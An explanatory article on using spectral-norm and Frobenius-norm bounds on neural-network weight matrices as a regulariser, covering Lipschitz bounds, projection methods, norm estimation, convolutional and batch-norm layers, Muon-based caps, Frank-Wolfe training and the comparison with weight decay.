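# Spectral-norm and Frobenius-norm bounds on neural network weights as a regulariser

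## Matrix norms, norm bounds and why small weights regularise

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of numbers called a weight matrix. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A norm bound limits how large each weight matrix may become during training. Whoever trains the network chooses a measure of size, usually the spectral norm or the Frobenius norm (both defined below), and a limit c, and the training program shrinks any matrix whose size exceeds c. The usual purpose is regularisation, which means helping the network do well on data outside its training set. Engineers also use norm bounds to make networks less sensitive to small changes in the input and, in recent work on large language models, to keep training stable.

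Written out, a layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by the weight matrix W, adds a list of offsets b (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation, to each result:

output = φ(Wx + b)

Each row of W holds the weights on one unit's incoming connections. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. φ allows a stack of layers to represent very complicated functions instead of reducing to a single matrix multiplication.

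That flexibility causes trouble when data are scarce. Some of the patterns in any finite training set are accidents of sampling, and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) point out in *Dropout* that a large network will learn these along with the real ones, though they are absent from the test data. This is called overfitting, which the textbook chapter *Generalization* describes as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution behind them. A regulariser is any device for reducing it. Overfitting is measured by the generalisation gap, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define as the expected loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training examples. In experiments people often report the gap in accuracy instead, so a classifier that gets 99% of its training images right and 92% of its test images has a gap of seven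 points. A network that gives the same answer to every input has almost no gap but is useless, so networks must ultimately be judged by their error on new data.

Norm bounds are deterministic regularisers, because they apply a fixed function to the weights and the same matrix always gives the same result. Dropout, the best-known random alternative, deletes each hidden unit with some probability (often one half) every time the network processes a training example, so each example trains a different thinned-out network. Other methods add random noise to the inputs or to the values inside the network. Training under a norm bound is still random, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, but the bound adds no randomness of its own. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since Srivastava and colleagues note that in simple cases one can average out dropout's noise analytically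 and get an equivalent deterministic rule.

### Two measures of a matrix

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by a factor called a singular value. The singular values are written σ1, σ2 and so on, largest first, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank r. The matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values.

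The spectral norm is σ1, the most the matrix can lengthen any vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and this always equals √(σ1² + σ2² + … + σr²). The two can never be very far apart in one direction, but they can be in the other:

spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ √r × spectral norm

The left inequality holds because the sum of squares already includes σ1². The right one holds because each of the r terms in the sum is at most σ1². The two norms are equal if only one singular value is nonzero, and the Frobenius norm is √r times the spectral norm if all r singular values are the same.

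The 3 × 3 diagonal matrix with entries 4, 2 and 1 has those entries as its singular values. Its spectral norm is 4, and its Frobenius norm is √(16 + 4 + 1) = √21 ≈ 4.58, which lies between 4 and √3 × 4 ≈ 6.93. The matrix stretches a unit vector along the first axis to length 4. It stretches a unit vector pointing equally along all three axes to length √7 ≈ 2.65, which is also the root-mean-square stretch over all directions. So the spectral norm gives the largest stretch, while the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of inputs gives a typical one.

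Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, here 21/16 ≈ 1.31. It always lies between 1 and the true rank, and scaling the matrix doesn't change it. A value of 1.31 for a rank-3 matrix means that one direction dominates, with σ1 alone contributing about three quarters (16/21) of the sum of squared singular values.

The choice of norm matters a lot in wide layers. Capping the Frobenius norm at c also keeps the spectral norm at or below c, but capping the spectral norm at c can leave the Frobenius norm much larger. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose singular values all equal 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 31.6. A cap of 1 on the spectral norm would not change this matrix, but a cap of 1 on the Frobenius norm would shrink it more than thirtyfold.

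### From one layer to a whole network

The spectral norm owes its importance to a property of functions called the Lipschitz constant. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function can show. For the linear part of a layer it is easy to find. The bias cancels in the subtraction, which leaves W(x − y), and the most W can lengthen any vector is its spectral norm.

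For an activation applied number by number, the constant is the steepest slope. Luo and colleagues list it as 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Now chain two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2 and 1-Lipschitz activations. If two inputs lie a distance d apart, they are at most σ1(W1) × d apart after the first matrix, and the activation cannot increase that. The second matrix multiplies the distance by at most σ1(W2). Carrying on through L layers gives the layer-product bound:

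Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ σ1(W1) × σ1(W2) × … × σ1(WL)

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, reach the same result in a way that makes the mechanism easier to see. Near any input, a ReLU layer switches some units off and leaves the others unchanged, so it acts as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The network is then locally a product of matrices, and the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. Replacing the spectral norms with Frobenius norms gives a valid but looser bound.

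Because the factors multiply, depth magnifies small differences in the cap. Fifty layers with spectral norm 1 cannot increase the distance between two inputs, but at 1.1 each they could increase it by a factor of up to about 117. Each GELU activation multiplies the bound by a further 1.13, which comes to more than a factor of four over twelve layers. Many modern networks have residual blocks, which add a block's input back to its output. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the block's inner part has Lipschitz constant k, the whole block has a constant of at most 1 + k, so even very small weights leave that bound at 1 or above.

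The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it can be far too high. Suppose a network applies A = diag(2, ½), then ReLU, then B = diag(½, 2). Both matrices have spectral norm 2, so the bound is 4. But B undoes A's scaling of each coordinate, so the network only sets negative coordinates to zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. With five such pairs in sequence, the bound is 1,024 but the Lipschitz constant is still 1.

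The product bound is loose here because B shrinks the direction that A stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that the bound is exact only if every activation layer maps the top output direction of one matrix onto the top input direction of the next. In practice these directions tend to misalign. In an idealised case, with random directions and a first singular value much larger than the rest, they calculate that each activation layer reduces the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π, so for five layers the product is roughly 100 times too high. They also prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. This is a large part of why the product bound is still used. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably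 the most popular bound for large networks. The paper attributes some of the looseness to the bound holding for any 1-Lipschitz activation, without using the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the product bound is. For a small ReLU classifier trained on two-dimensional data, they sampled a million points and found a steepest slope of about 144, against a product bound of 389, which is tolerable. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they found at the data. Missed steeper points are unlikely to explain a gap that large. For the smaller ResNet18, the slopes rose by less than a factor of two when they searched mixtures of the 1,000 most sensitive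 images.

So a small product guarantees an insensitive network, but we can infer almost nothing from a large one. Capping each layer separately can also shrink the function more than the guarantee requires. In the example with A and B, a spectral cap of 1 on each matrix would lower both 2s to 1 and halve the network's output, even though the original function already had a Lipschitz constant of 1.

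### Why smaller weights should generalise better

The Lipschitz argument for small weights is that they limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Test inputs differ somewhat from training inputs, so a network whose output jumps under small changes will probably get some test inputs wrong. The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) explains that large weights make a single unit's output switch sharply, so preferring small weights means preferring smooth functions.

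An older argument for penalising the Frobenius norm concerns which solution training selects when many fit the data. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) analyses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding ½λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the decay. That sum equals the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. In the linear case, which the paper works out in full, having fewer examples than weights leaves some components of the weight vector undetermined, so many vectors fit the data perfectly. Without decay, those components keep their initial values. Any decay, however weak, sends them to zero and so selects the smallest vector that fits, which the paper shows is the best choice on average.

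Their other result is that when the training targets are noisy, decay also stops the network from fitting some of the noise. The best λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the average squared size of the true weights, so noisier data need more decay. For networks with hidden layers, they could extend the argument only near a solution. They concede that nobody can prove in general that the smallest solution is the best one, and appeal to Ockham's razor instead. They tested decay on NetTalk, a task of turning written English into phonemes, using a network of about 8,400 weights trained on 400 to 5,000 words. Decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 unseen words, but the improvement in the share of wrong phonemes was less pronounced.

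Counting bits makes the appeal to simplicity more exact. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple* treats the weights as a message to encode. If the code assumes that the weights come from a Gaussian centred on zero, the message's length grows in proportion to the sum of their squares. Minimising that length plus the length of the encoded errors gives ordinary weight decay.

Krogh and Hertz doubted that the number of weights determines a network's complexity, and later experience supports this. According to the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, deep networks often fit their training data perfectly, and making them even more expressive can reduce the error on new data. A parameter count can't explain this, and the size of the weights is one candidate for a better measure. Weights also don't stay small by themselves. When Khromov and Singh trained a network with 256 hidden units and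 no explicit regulariser, its product bound grew 66-fold from its starting value, and the steepest slope at the training data grew 63-fold. The generalisation theorems, covered later, address whether any of this guarantees something about test error.

### Balls, spheres, penalties and the max-norm rule

A norm-ball constraint limits a matrix's norm to at most c and leaves matrices already within that limit unchanged. A norm-sphere constraint fixes the norm at c, so it also scales small matrices up. A penalty such as weight decay adds a term to the loss that grows with the norm, which discourages large weights without forbidding them. For example, a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 would stay unchanged under a spectral-norm ball constraint of radius 5, grow by a quarter under a sphere constraint of the same radius, and shrink slightly at every step under weight decay.

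Norm penalties came before norm constraints. Krogh and Hertz credit a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton with the observation that weight decay helps. Norm constraints entered common use in deep learning alongside dropout. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) capped the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector, scaling the vector down whenever an update pushed it over the cap. They preferred a constraint to a penalty because it holds however large the update is. That let them start with a very large learning rate (10.0 in their experiments on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits) and reduce it gradually, which they thought allowed a much wider search of weight space. Their best cap on MNIST was a squared length of 15.

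Srivastava and colleagues called this max-norm regularisation and compared it with other methods on MNIST. They used one architecture throughout and tuned each method's settings on separate validation data.

| Regulariser | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Squared-weight (L2) penalty | 1.62% |
| Max-norm | 1.35% |
| Dropout + L2 penalty | 1.25% |
| Dropout + max-norm | 1.05% |

The cap beat the penalty both with and without dropout. The gap between the first two rows is 27 of the 10,000 test images, on a single easy benchmark. The max-norm figure of 1.35% is the relevant one for deterministic regularisation because it was obtained without dropout. The cap alone gave a good part of the improvement, and adding dropout gave more.

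Max-norm limits the length of each row of a weight matrix, which is a weaker condition than the same limit on the norm of the whole matrix. If a layer has n units and each row has length at most c, the Frobenius norm can be as large as c√n. The spectral norm can be that large too, if all the rows point the same way. For an 800-unit layer, a size Hinton and colleagues used, limiting the squared row length to 15 allows either norm to reach about 110.

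## How a norm bound is enforced during training

Hinton and colleagues applied their max-norm cap by checking each unit's incoming weights after every update and scaling down any that had grown too long. The same routine works for a whole matrix. Gouk and colleagues write it as an algorithm, a form of projected gradient training, that repeats four steps until training ends:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples.
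2. Let the optimiser update every weight matrix as usual, ignoring the bound.
3. Measure the norm of each updated matrix.
4. Replace each matrix W with W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

If a matrix has norm 3 and the cap c is 2, the maximum in step 4 is 1.5, and dividing by it brings the norm down to 2. If the norm is 1.5, the maximum is 1 and the matrix doesn't change. The gradient doesn't involve the bound, so the routine works with any optimiser. Gouk and colleagues ran it with stochastic gradient descent with momentum and with AMSGrad, a variant of Adam. They use the same c for all layers, so a plain chain of L layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most c^L.

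Step 4, the projection, should move a matrix to the nearest member of the allowed set. For a Frobenius bound, dividing the matrix by a number does this exactly. The Frobenius norm treats the matrix as one long list of numbers, so the allowed set is a ball centred on zero, and the nearest point of the ball lies on the straight line from the matrix to zero. The matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 4.58. A cap of 2 shrinks every entry to 44% of its value, leaving singular values of about 1.75, 0.87 and 0.44.

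Pokutta, Spiegel and Zimmer (2020) point out in *Deep Neural Network Training with Frank-Wolfe* that Adam and related optimisers scale each weight's step differently, so in theory the projection should measure distance with the same scaling. Plain rescaling after an Adam step still puts the matrix inside the ball, so the bound holds, but the usual convergence theory no longer applies. Gouk and colleagues saw fast convergence with AMSGrad anyway.

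### Clipping and rescaling

A spectral bound allows two natural maps. Rescaling divides the whole matrix by σ1/c, as in step 4. Clipping lowers each singular value above c to c and leaves the others alone. Here is what each does to singular values of 4, 2 and 1 when c = 2:

| Map | New singular values | Spectral distance moved | Frobenius distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
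| Rescaling | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2 | √5.25 ≈ 2.29 |

Suppose a matrix has singular values 4, 2 and 1, and the spectral-norm bound is 2. Clipping changes the singular values by 2, 0 and 0, and rescaling changes them by 2, 1 and 0.5. If distance is the spectral norm of the difference between the old and new matrices, both maps give a nearest matrix, because a matrix of norm 4 is at least 2 away from any matrix of norm 2 or less. Gouk and colleagues measure distance this way, so they are right to call their rescaling a projection. In Frobenius distance, only clipping gives the nearest matrix, a known result that Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2019) build on in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. Plain gradient descent is based on Frobenius distance, so clipping is the map required by the theory of projected gradient descent.

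The choice between clipping and rescaling matters more when training repeats the projection thousands of times. Suppose a layer's largest singular value, σ1, is at the cap, and each update increases it by 1% and leaves the others unchanged. Clipping reverses the increase and changes nothing else. Rescaling divides every singular value by 1.01, so after 100 updates the others have fallen to 37% of their starting values. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, object to rescaling because it can replace a layer with one that behaves very differently, which may hinder training. Rescaling remains common because it requires only σ1, whereas clipping also requires the singular vectors for every singular value above the cap.

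### Measuring the spectral norm

Computing the Frobenius norm takes one pass over the entries of a matrix, about a million multiplications for a 1,000 × 1,000 layer. The spectral norm has no comparable formula. A full singular value decomposition (SVD) gives it by finding all the singular values and their directions, but this takes on the order of a billion operations for the same layer, too many to repeat after every update.

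Most methods estimate σ1, the largest singular value of W, by power iteration. This starts with a random vector x and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped). The estimate of σ1 is ‖Wx‖/‖x‖, the factor by which W stretches the final x. Each round takes about two passes over the matrix. It multiplies the part of x along the i-th input direction by σi², so x gradually lines up with the direction that has the largest singular value. For singular values 4, 2 and 1 and a starting vector with equal parts along all three directions, the estimate begins at 2.65 and reaches 3.90 after one round and 3.994 after two.

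Power iteration is slow when σ1 and σ2 are close. Each round shrinks the second direction's share, relative to the first, by a factor of (σ2/σ1)². That factor is 0.25 for singular values of 4 and 2, but 0.95 for 4 and 3.9, where halving the share takes about fourteen rounds. If those were the only two singular values, the estimate of σ1 would still lie between 3.9 and 4, so the estimated direction would be less accurate than the estimated value. Wide layers are harder because many singular values can be close to the largest. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) tested power iteration on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. It needed more than 2,000 rounds to converge fully, and up to 5,000 for some matrices. Going from 10 rounds to 100 reduced the relative error only tenfold.

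Power iteration also never overestimates the norm, because its estimate is the stretch of a single vector and the matrix stretches no vector by more than σ1. An underestimate makes the projection too weak. If the true norm is 4, the estimate is 3.6 and the cap c is 2, the program divides the matrix by 1.8 and the layer ends up with a norm of 2.22, 11% over the cap. If all the layers of a 20-layer network were over by that much, the layer-product bound would be about eight times what the designer intended. If the estimate falls below c while the true norm is above it, the program leaves the matrix unchanged.

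A warm start removes much of this error. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the top direction from the last step is a good starting vector for the next. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that after a few training steps, one round per update was enough to track the largest singular values. This works well in practice but gives no guarantee, since the estimate can still lag behind when the weights change quickly.

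Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced, errs in the safe direction. It multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares every singular value, then does the same to the result, and so on. After each squaring, the program takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with the matching root. For singular values 4, 2 and 1:

- with no squaring, the bound is √(4² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 4.58
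- after one squaring, it is (16² + 4² + 1²)^(1/4) ≈ 4.065
- after two, it is (256² + 16² + 1²)^(1/8) ≈ 4.002

Each estimate from Gram iteration is an upper bound on σ1, because the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. On the random matrices, the method converged in under 15 rounds every time. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the theorem to any matrix norm. The estimates still converge to σ1, and they stay above it whenever the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The matrix entries grow so quickly that the program has to rescale the matrix at each round and correct for this at the end. Gram iteration also needs the matrix written out in full, whereas power iteration needs only a way to multiply by it.

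Choosing a different norm can avoid the estimation problem. Gouk and colleagues also cap a matrix's largest column sum and largest row sum of absolute values, both of which a program can compute exactly in one pass. The largest column sum is the most the matrix can enlarge a vector whose size is measured by the sum of its absolute entries. The largest row sum is the most it can enlarge a vector whose size is measured by its largest absolute entry.

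### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the input, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. With 3 × 3 patches and 64 input and 64 output channels, the kernel has 36,864 weights. The layer is still a linear map, but on a 32 × 32 image its full matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 4.3 billion entries, most of them zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm of this full matrix.

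As a shortcut, Yoshida and Miyato rearranged the kernel into an ordinary matrix with one row per output channel and used that matrix's spectral norm in place of the layer's, but this can be too low. For example, if a layer has one channel and a 3 × 3 kernel of ones, the rearranged kernel is a row of nine ones with norm 3. But the layer adds up nine neighbouring pixels, so away from the edges it multiplies a uniform grey image by 9. If the kernel has a single 1 and eight zeros, the layer copies the image, and both norms are 1. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the rearranged norm can therefore be right or three times too low, so capping it limits each layer to a different and unknown degree.

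The shortcut can be corrected so that it never underestimates the norm. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) describes an earlier bound that rearranges the kernel in four ways, takes the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiplies it by the square root of the number of positions in the patch, here 3. This gives 9 for the kernel of ones, which is exact, but 3 instead of 1 for the copying kernel. Such overestimates multiply across layers. Delattre and colleagues calculated that the product of these layer bounds was about 88 times their reference value for ResNet18 and about 84,000 times for a 152-layer network.

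Gouk and colleagues showed how to run power iteration on a convolutional layer's true matrix W without writing the matrix out. Each round multiplies by W using the layer's forward convolution, then by Wᵀ using the transposed convolution from backpropagation. This automatically accounts for the layer's stride (how far the patch moves between outputs) and padding (how the layer fills in pixels beyond the image's edge). Each round processes one vector instead of a whole batch of images, so a few rounds add little to training time.

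Sedghi and colleagues found the exact singular values, all of them, for layers with stride 1 and wrap-around padding, where the right edge of the image joins the left and the top joins the bottom. Such a layer responds to a pure wave pattern with a wave of the same frequency, so different frequencies never mix. The calculation uses this to break the huge matrix into many small ones:

1. Pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image, n × n, and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform for every pair of input and output channels.
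2. For each of the n² frequencies, collect the transformed values into a small m × m matrix, where m is the number of channels.
3. Find the singular values of each small matrix. Together they are the singular values of the layer.

All of this takes two lines of NumPy. The running time grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for an SVD of the full matrix. For the 32 × 32, 64-channel layer above, that is about a million times less work, ignoring constant factors.

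To enforce the bound, one clips the singular values of every small matrix and transforms back. The result is the nearest convolution in Frobenius distance that meets the bound, but its kernel may be as large as the image. Sedghi and colleagues cut the kernel back to 3 × 3 by setting the other entries to zero. *On regularization for a convolutional kernel in neural networks* (2019) points out that this cut may push the norm over the bound again. Alternating the clip and the cut indefinitely would converge to a small kernel that satisfies the bound. Sedghi and colleagues found that one round often came close. Since training changes the kernel slowly, they ran one round every 100 updates, each continuing from the last.

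The exact method's running time depends on the network and on how often the method runs. When Sedghi and colleagues clipped after every update, 10,000 batches took 11,004 seconds. Clipping the rearranged kernel took longer (14,490 seconds), probably because a graphics processor can handle the exact method's small matrices in parallel. Delattre and colleagues instead timed the training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images) with a penalty on any layer whose norm exceeded 1, which required computing every layer's norm at every step.

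| How the program computed each layer's norm | Seconds per pass through the training data |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 11.4 |
| Gram iteration | 31.9 |
| Four rearrangements of the kernel | 38.4 |
| Power iteration by convolution | 95.0 |
| Exact singular values | 6,750 |

Gram iteration is fast here because it works on the same small matrices, one per frequency, without fully decomposing them. It therefore assumes wrap-around padding, while most image networks pad with zeros. On ResNet18, Gram iteration gave a layer-product bound 1.47 times the reference. The exact method gave the same ratio, so the excess comes from the padding assumption, not the iteration. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that for padding other than wrap-around, the errors of these methods grow sharply with the number of channels.

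FastClip handles convolutions with any padding or stride. It finds the top singular value and its direction v by power iteration, then adjusts the kernel by gradient descent until the layer stretches v by the bound c. For an ordinary weight matrix, one gradient step of size 1 achieves this exactly, while convolutions need several slightly smaller steps. FastClip corrects one singular value at a time, once every 100 updates. It changes only the small kernel, so the result doesn't have to be truncated to the original kernel size. Unlike true clipping, this correction also changes other singular values, because a small kernel has far fewer free parameters than the layer has singular values. In the extreme case of a 1 × 1 kernel with one channel, all the singular values are equal and change together.

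### Batch norm and residual blocks

Capping every weight matrix does not by itself bound the network's Lipschitz constant, because other layers, mainly batch norm, can also enlarge distances. During training, batch norm subtracts each channel's mean over the batch, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and multiplies by a learned scale γ. Gouk and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across channels. For example, batch norm multiplies differences by ten in a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a γ of 1.

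Batch norm can undo a cap on the layer before it. If a projection shrinks a convolution tenfold, the standard deviations of its outputs also shrink tenfold, so batch norm divides by numbers ten times smaller. In a small network trained on MNIST, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the lower they set the cap on the convolution, the larger the norm of the batch norm layer became, and the norm of the two together fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 whose convolutions they had clipped to a norm of 1, some pairs of convolution and batch norm still had large norms.

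Gouk and colleagues also apply the projection rule to batch norm's scale parameters γ, using a running average of the variance because the variance of a single batch is noisy. Capping the layer and batch norm separately gives a valid bound, but it can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose a layer scales two channels by 1 and 0.1, and batch norm then scales them by 1 and 10. The pair has norm 1, but the product of the separate norms is 10, and capping batch norm at 1 would leave the weak channel ten times weaker. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that capping the two separately hindered training. They instead clipped the convolution and the convolution–batch norm pair, leaving batch norm itself uncapped. The norms of the pairs moved towards 1 even where the norm of batch norm alone reached about 10.

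A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its Lipschitz bound is 1 plus the product of those layers' Lipschitz constants. With every inner layer capped at 1, each block can double the distance between two inputs, and eight blocks can multiply it by 256. If each block has two inner convolutions, capping both at 0.5 lowers the factor to 1.25 per block, or about 6 over eight blocks.

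Averaging a residual block's input with the output of its inner part, instead of adding them, stops the Lipschitz bound from growing with depth. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, following earlier experiments, halve the sum in each block of their ResNet-18, so a block is 1-Lipschitz if its inner part is. But this also halves the weight of the original input at every block, leaving 1/256 after eight. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use a gentler average that gives the input a weight of (N − 1)/N and the inner part a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of layers. With eight layers, the original input keeps about a third of its weight, and the bound is still 1.

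### Caps built from polynomials

Newhouse and colleagues wanted to clip all the singular values of large matrices after every update without computing an SVD. They used polynomials with only odd powers of the matrix, which change all its singular values at once without changing its singular vectors. For example, if W has singular values σi, then WWᵀW has the same singular vectors and singular values σi³. Computing these polynomials takes only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. Ordinary weight decay is the simplest such polynomial, since it multiplies every singular value by the same number slightly below 1.

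Their spectral soft cap applies two polynomials in turn, with a strength α:

p₁(x) = x − αx³, then p₂(x) = x + αx³

For small x the cubic terms nearly cancel, leaving a reduction of roughly 3α²x⁵. Because of the fifth power, the cap shrinks large singular values proportionally much more than small ones. With α = 0.2, a singular value of 1 falls by about 10%, one of 0.5 by 0.7%, and one of 0.2 by 0.02%.

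The soft cap guarantees a bound only if the size of each update is known in advance. Muon, an optimiser whose updates have nearly equal singular values, meets this condition, because the spectral norm of its update is at most the learning rate η (provided its own internal polynomial never overshoots 1). If a matrix starts with spectral norm at most σmax, it has norm at most σmax + η after the update. With weight decay λ as well, the limit is

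k = σmax(1 − λη) + η

The program then picks the smallest α for which p₂(p₁(k)) = σmax by solving a quartic equation. This puts the matrix back inside the ball, so the same argument applies to the next step. For example, with σmax = 1, η = 0.1 and no weight decay, k is 1.1 and α is about 0.159. This α shrinks a singular value of 0.5 by less than half a percent, whereas weight decay strong enough to hold the same bound would shrink it by 10% per step.

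The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which every update points exactly along the matrix's top direction. Real updates seldom do, especially late in training, so the soft cap can pull the norm somewhat below σmax. Newhouse and colleagues offer no guarantee for AdamW, the standard optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, because nothing limits the spectral norm of its updates.

Their spectral hard cap comes closer to true clipping. It relies on the identity

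min(σ, c) = ½(σ + c − |c − σ|)

and on a fast approximation, also part of Muon, that sets all of a matrix's singular values to 1. The approximation has a small fixed error. This hardly matters while updates are large, but when the learning rate falls towards zero near the end of training, the errors can build up faster than the updates correct them. The soft cap avoids this by recalculating α as the learning rate changes.

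The spectral hammer sets only the largest singular value to σmax. With σmax = 2, it changes singular values of 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 2 and 1, as clipping would, but changes 4, 3 and 1 to 2, 3 and 1, leaving a spectral norm of 3. It therefore suits AdamW, whose updates tend to change the weights mainly in a few directions, better than Muon, whose updates change them in all directions. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, the norm exceeded its target for most of the 50 passes through the data with the hammer, but stayed at or below it with the soft cap, the hard cap or rescaling.

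A later variant, from *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026), clips singular values into a range after every update, which keeps small ones from vanishing as well as large ones from growing too large. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, argues that a matrix held at its norm limit can keep learning, because its smaller singular values can still grow, its top direction can rotate, and another direction can become the largest.

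### Frank-Wolfe training

Every method so far lets the weights leave the allowed set and then brings them back. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, never lets them leave. At each step it finds the point v of the allowed set that lies furthest in the downhill direction, and moves the weights part of the way towards it:

W ← (1 − α)W + αv, with α between 0 and 1

Norm balls are convex, so any weighted average of two points in the ball is also in the ball. If the starting weights are inside and each update takes a weighted average of the current weights and another point in the ball, all later weights are inside too, whatever the gradients are.

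The method is practical when v is easy to find. For a Frobenius ball of radius c, v is the negative gradient rescaled to length c. Pokutta and colleagues note that, away from the boundary, the resulting step is much like an ordinary gradient step. They found it helpful to divide the learning rate by the diameter of the ball, so that changing the bound did not also change the step size. They set each ball's size in proportion to the expected norm of the layer's random starting weights. Training took about as long as with ordinary gradient descent. The convergence theorem they cite is less reassuring, since it assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks lack, and a batch size equal to the total number of steps.

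For a spectral ball, v has the gradient's singular vectors, with the sign reversed, and every singular value equal to c. Apart from the factor c, this is the update that Muon approximates. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Sfyraki and Wang, who showed that Muon with weight decay is exactly Frank-Wolfe on a spectral-norm ball. Muon with weight decay multiplies W by 1 − λη and adds an update whose singular values are all η. Matching this to the Frank-Wolfe step gives α = λη and αc = η, so the radius c is 1/λ. A weight decay of 0.1 therefore keeps any matrix that starts inside the spectral-norm ball of radius 10 within it, at any learning rate for which λη is at most 1.

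## How norm bounds compare with weight decay

Weight decay also keeps weights small, but the engineer sets a different quantity. With a bound, the engineer chooses the largest norm a layer may have. With weight decay, the engineer chooses how strongly each step shrinks the weights, and the norm ends up wherever the shrinking balances the gradients. As optimisation problems, with L(W) for the training loss, the two are:

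bound: minimise L(W), subject to ‖W‖ ≤ c for every layer

penalty: minimise L(W) + λR(W)

For weight decay, R(W) is half the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms.

### When the two problems have the same solution

If a single weight w has loss ½(w − 3)² and is capped at 1, its best allowed value is w = 1. The penalised loss ½(w − 3)² + ½λw² is lowest at w = 3/(1 + λ), which is also 1 when λ = 2, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. At w = 1, the loss falls at a rate of 2 as w grows and the penalty rises at the same rate, so their sum is flat there. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove the general version in *Position*. If the loss and the constraint are both convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) and the constrained solution has a multiplier, that solution also minimises the penalised loss with λ set to the multiplier.

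The matching λ depends on the data. If the best unrestricted weight were 6 instead of 3, the cap would still give 1, but λ = 2 would give 2, and matching the cap would take λ = 5. If the best unrestricted weight were 0.5, the cap would leave it unchanged, while λ = 2 would shrink it to 0.17. So a cap of 1 on every layer corresponds to a different λ for each layer, and nobody knows these values before solving the problem.

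Without convexity, there may be no matching λ. Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example in which x lies between 0 and π/2 and the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, here 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. But the penalised loss cos x + λ sin x is concave, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. For λ below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For λ above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and so meets the limit, but cos x is 1, which is worse than 0.87.

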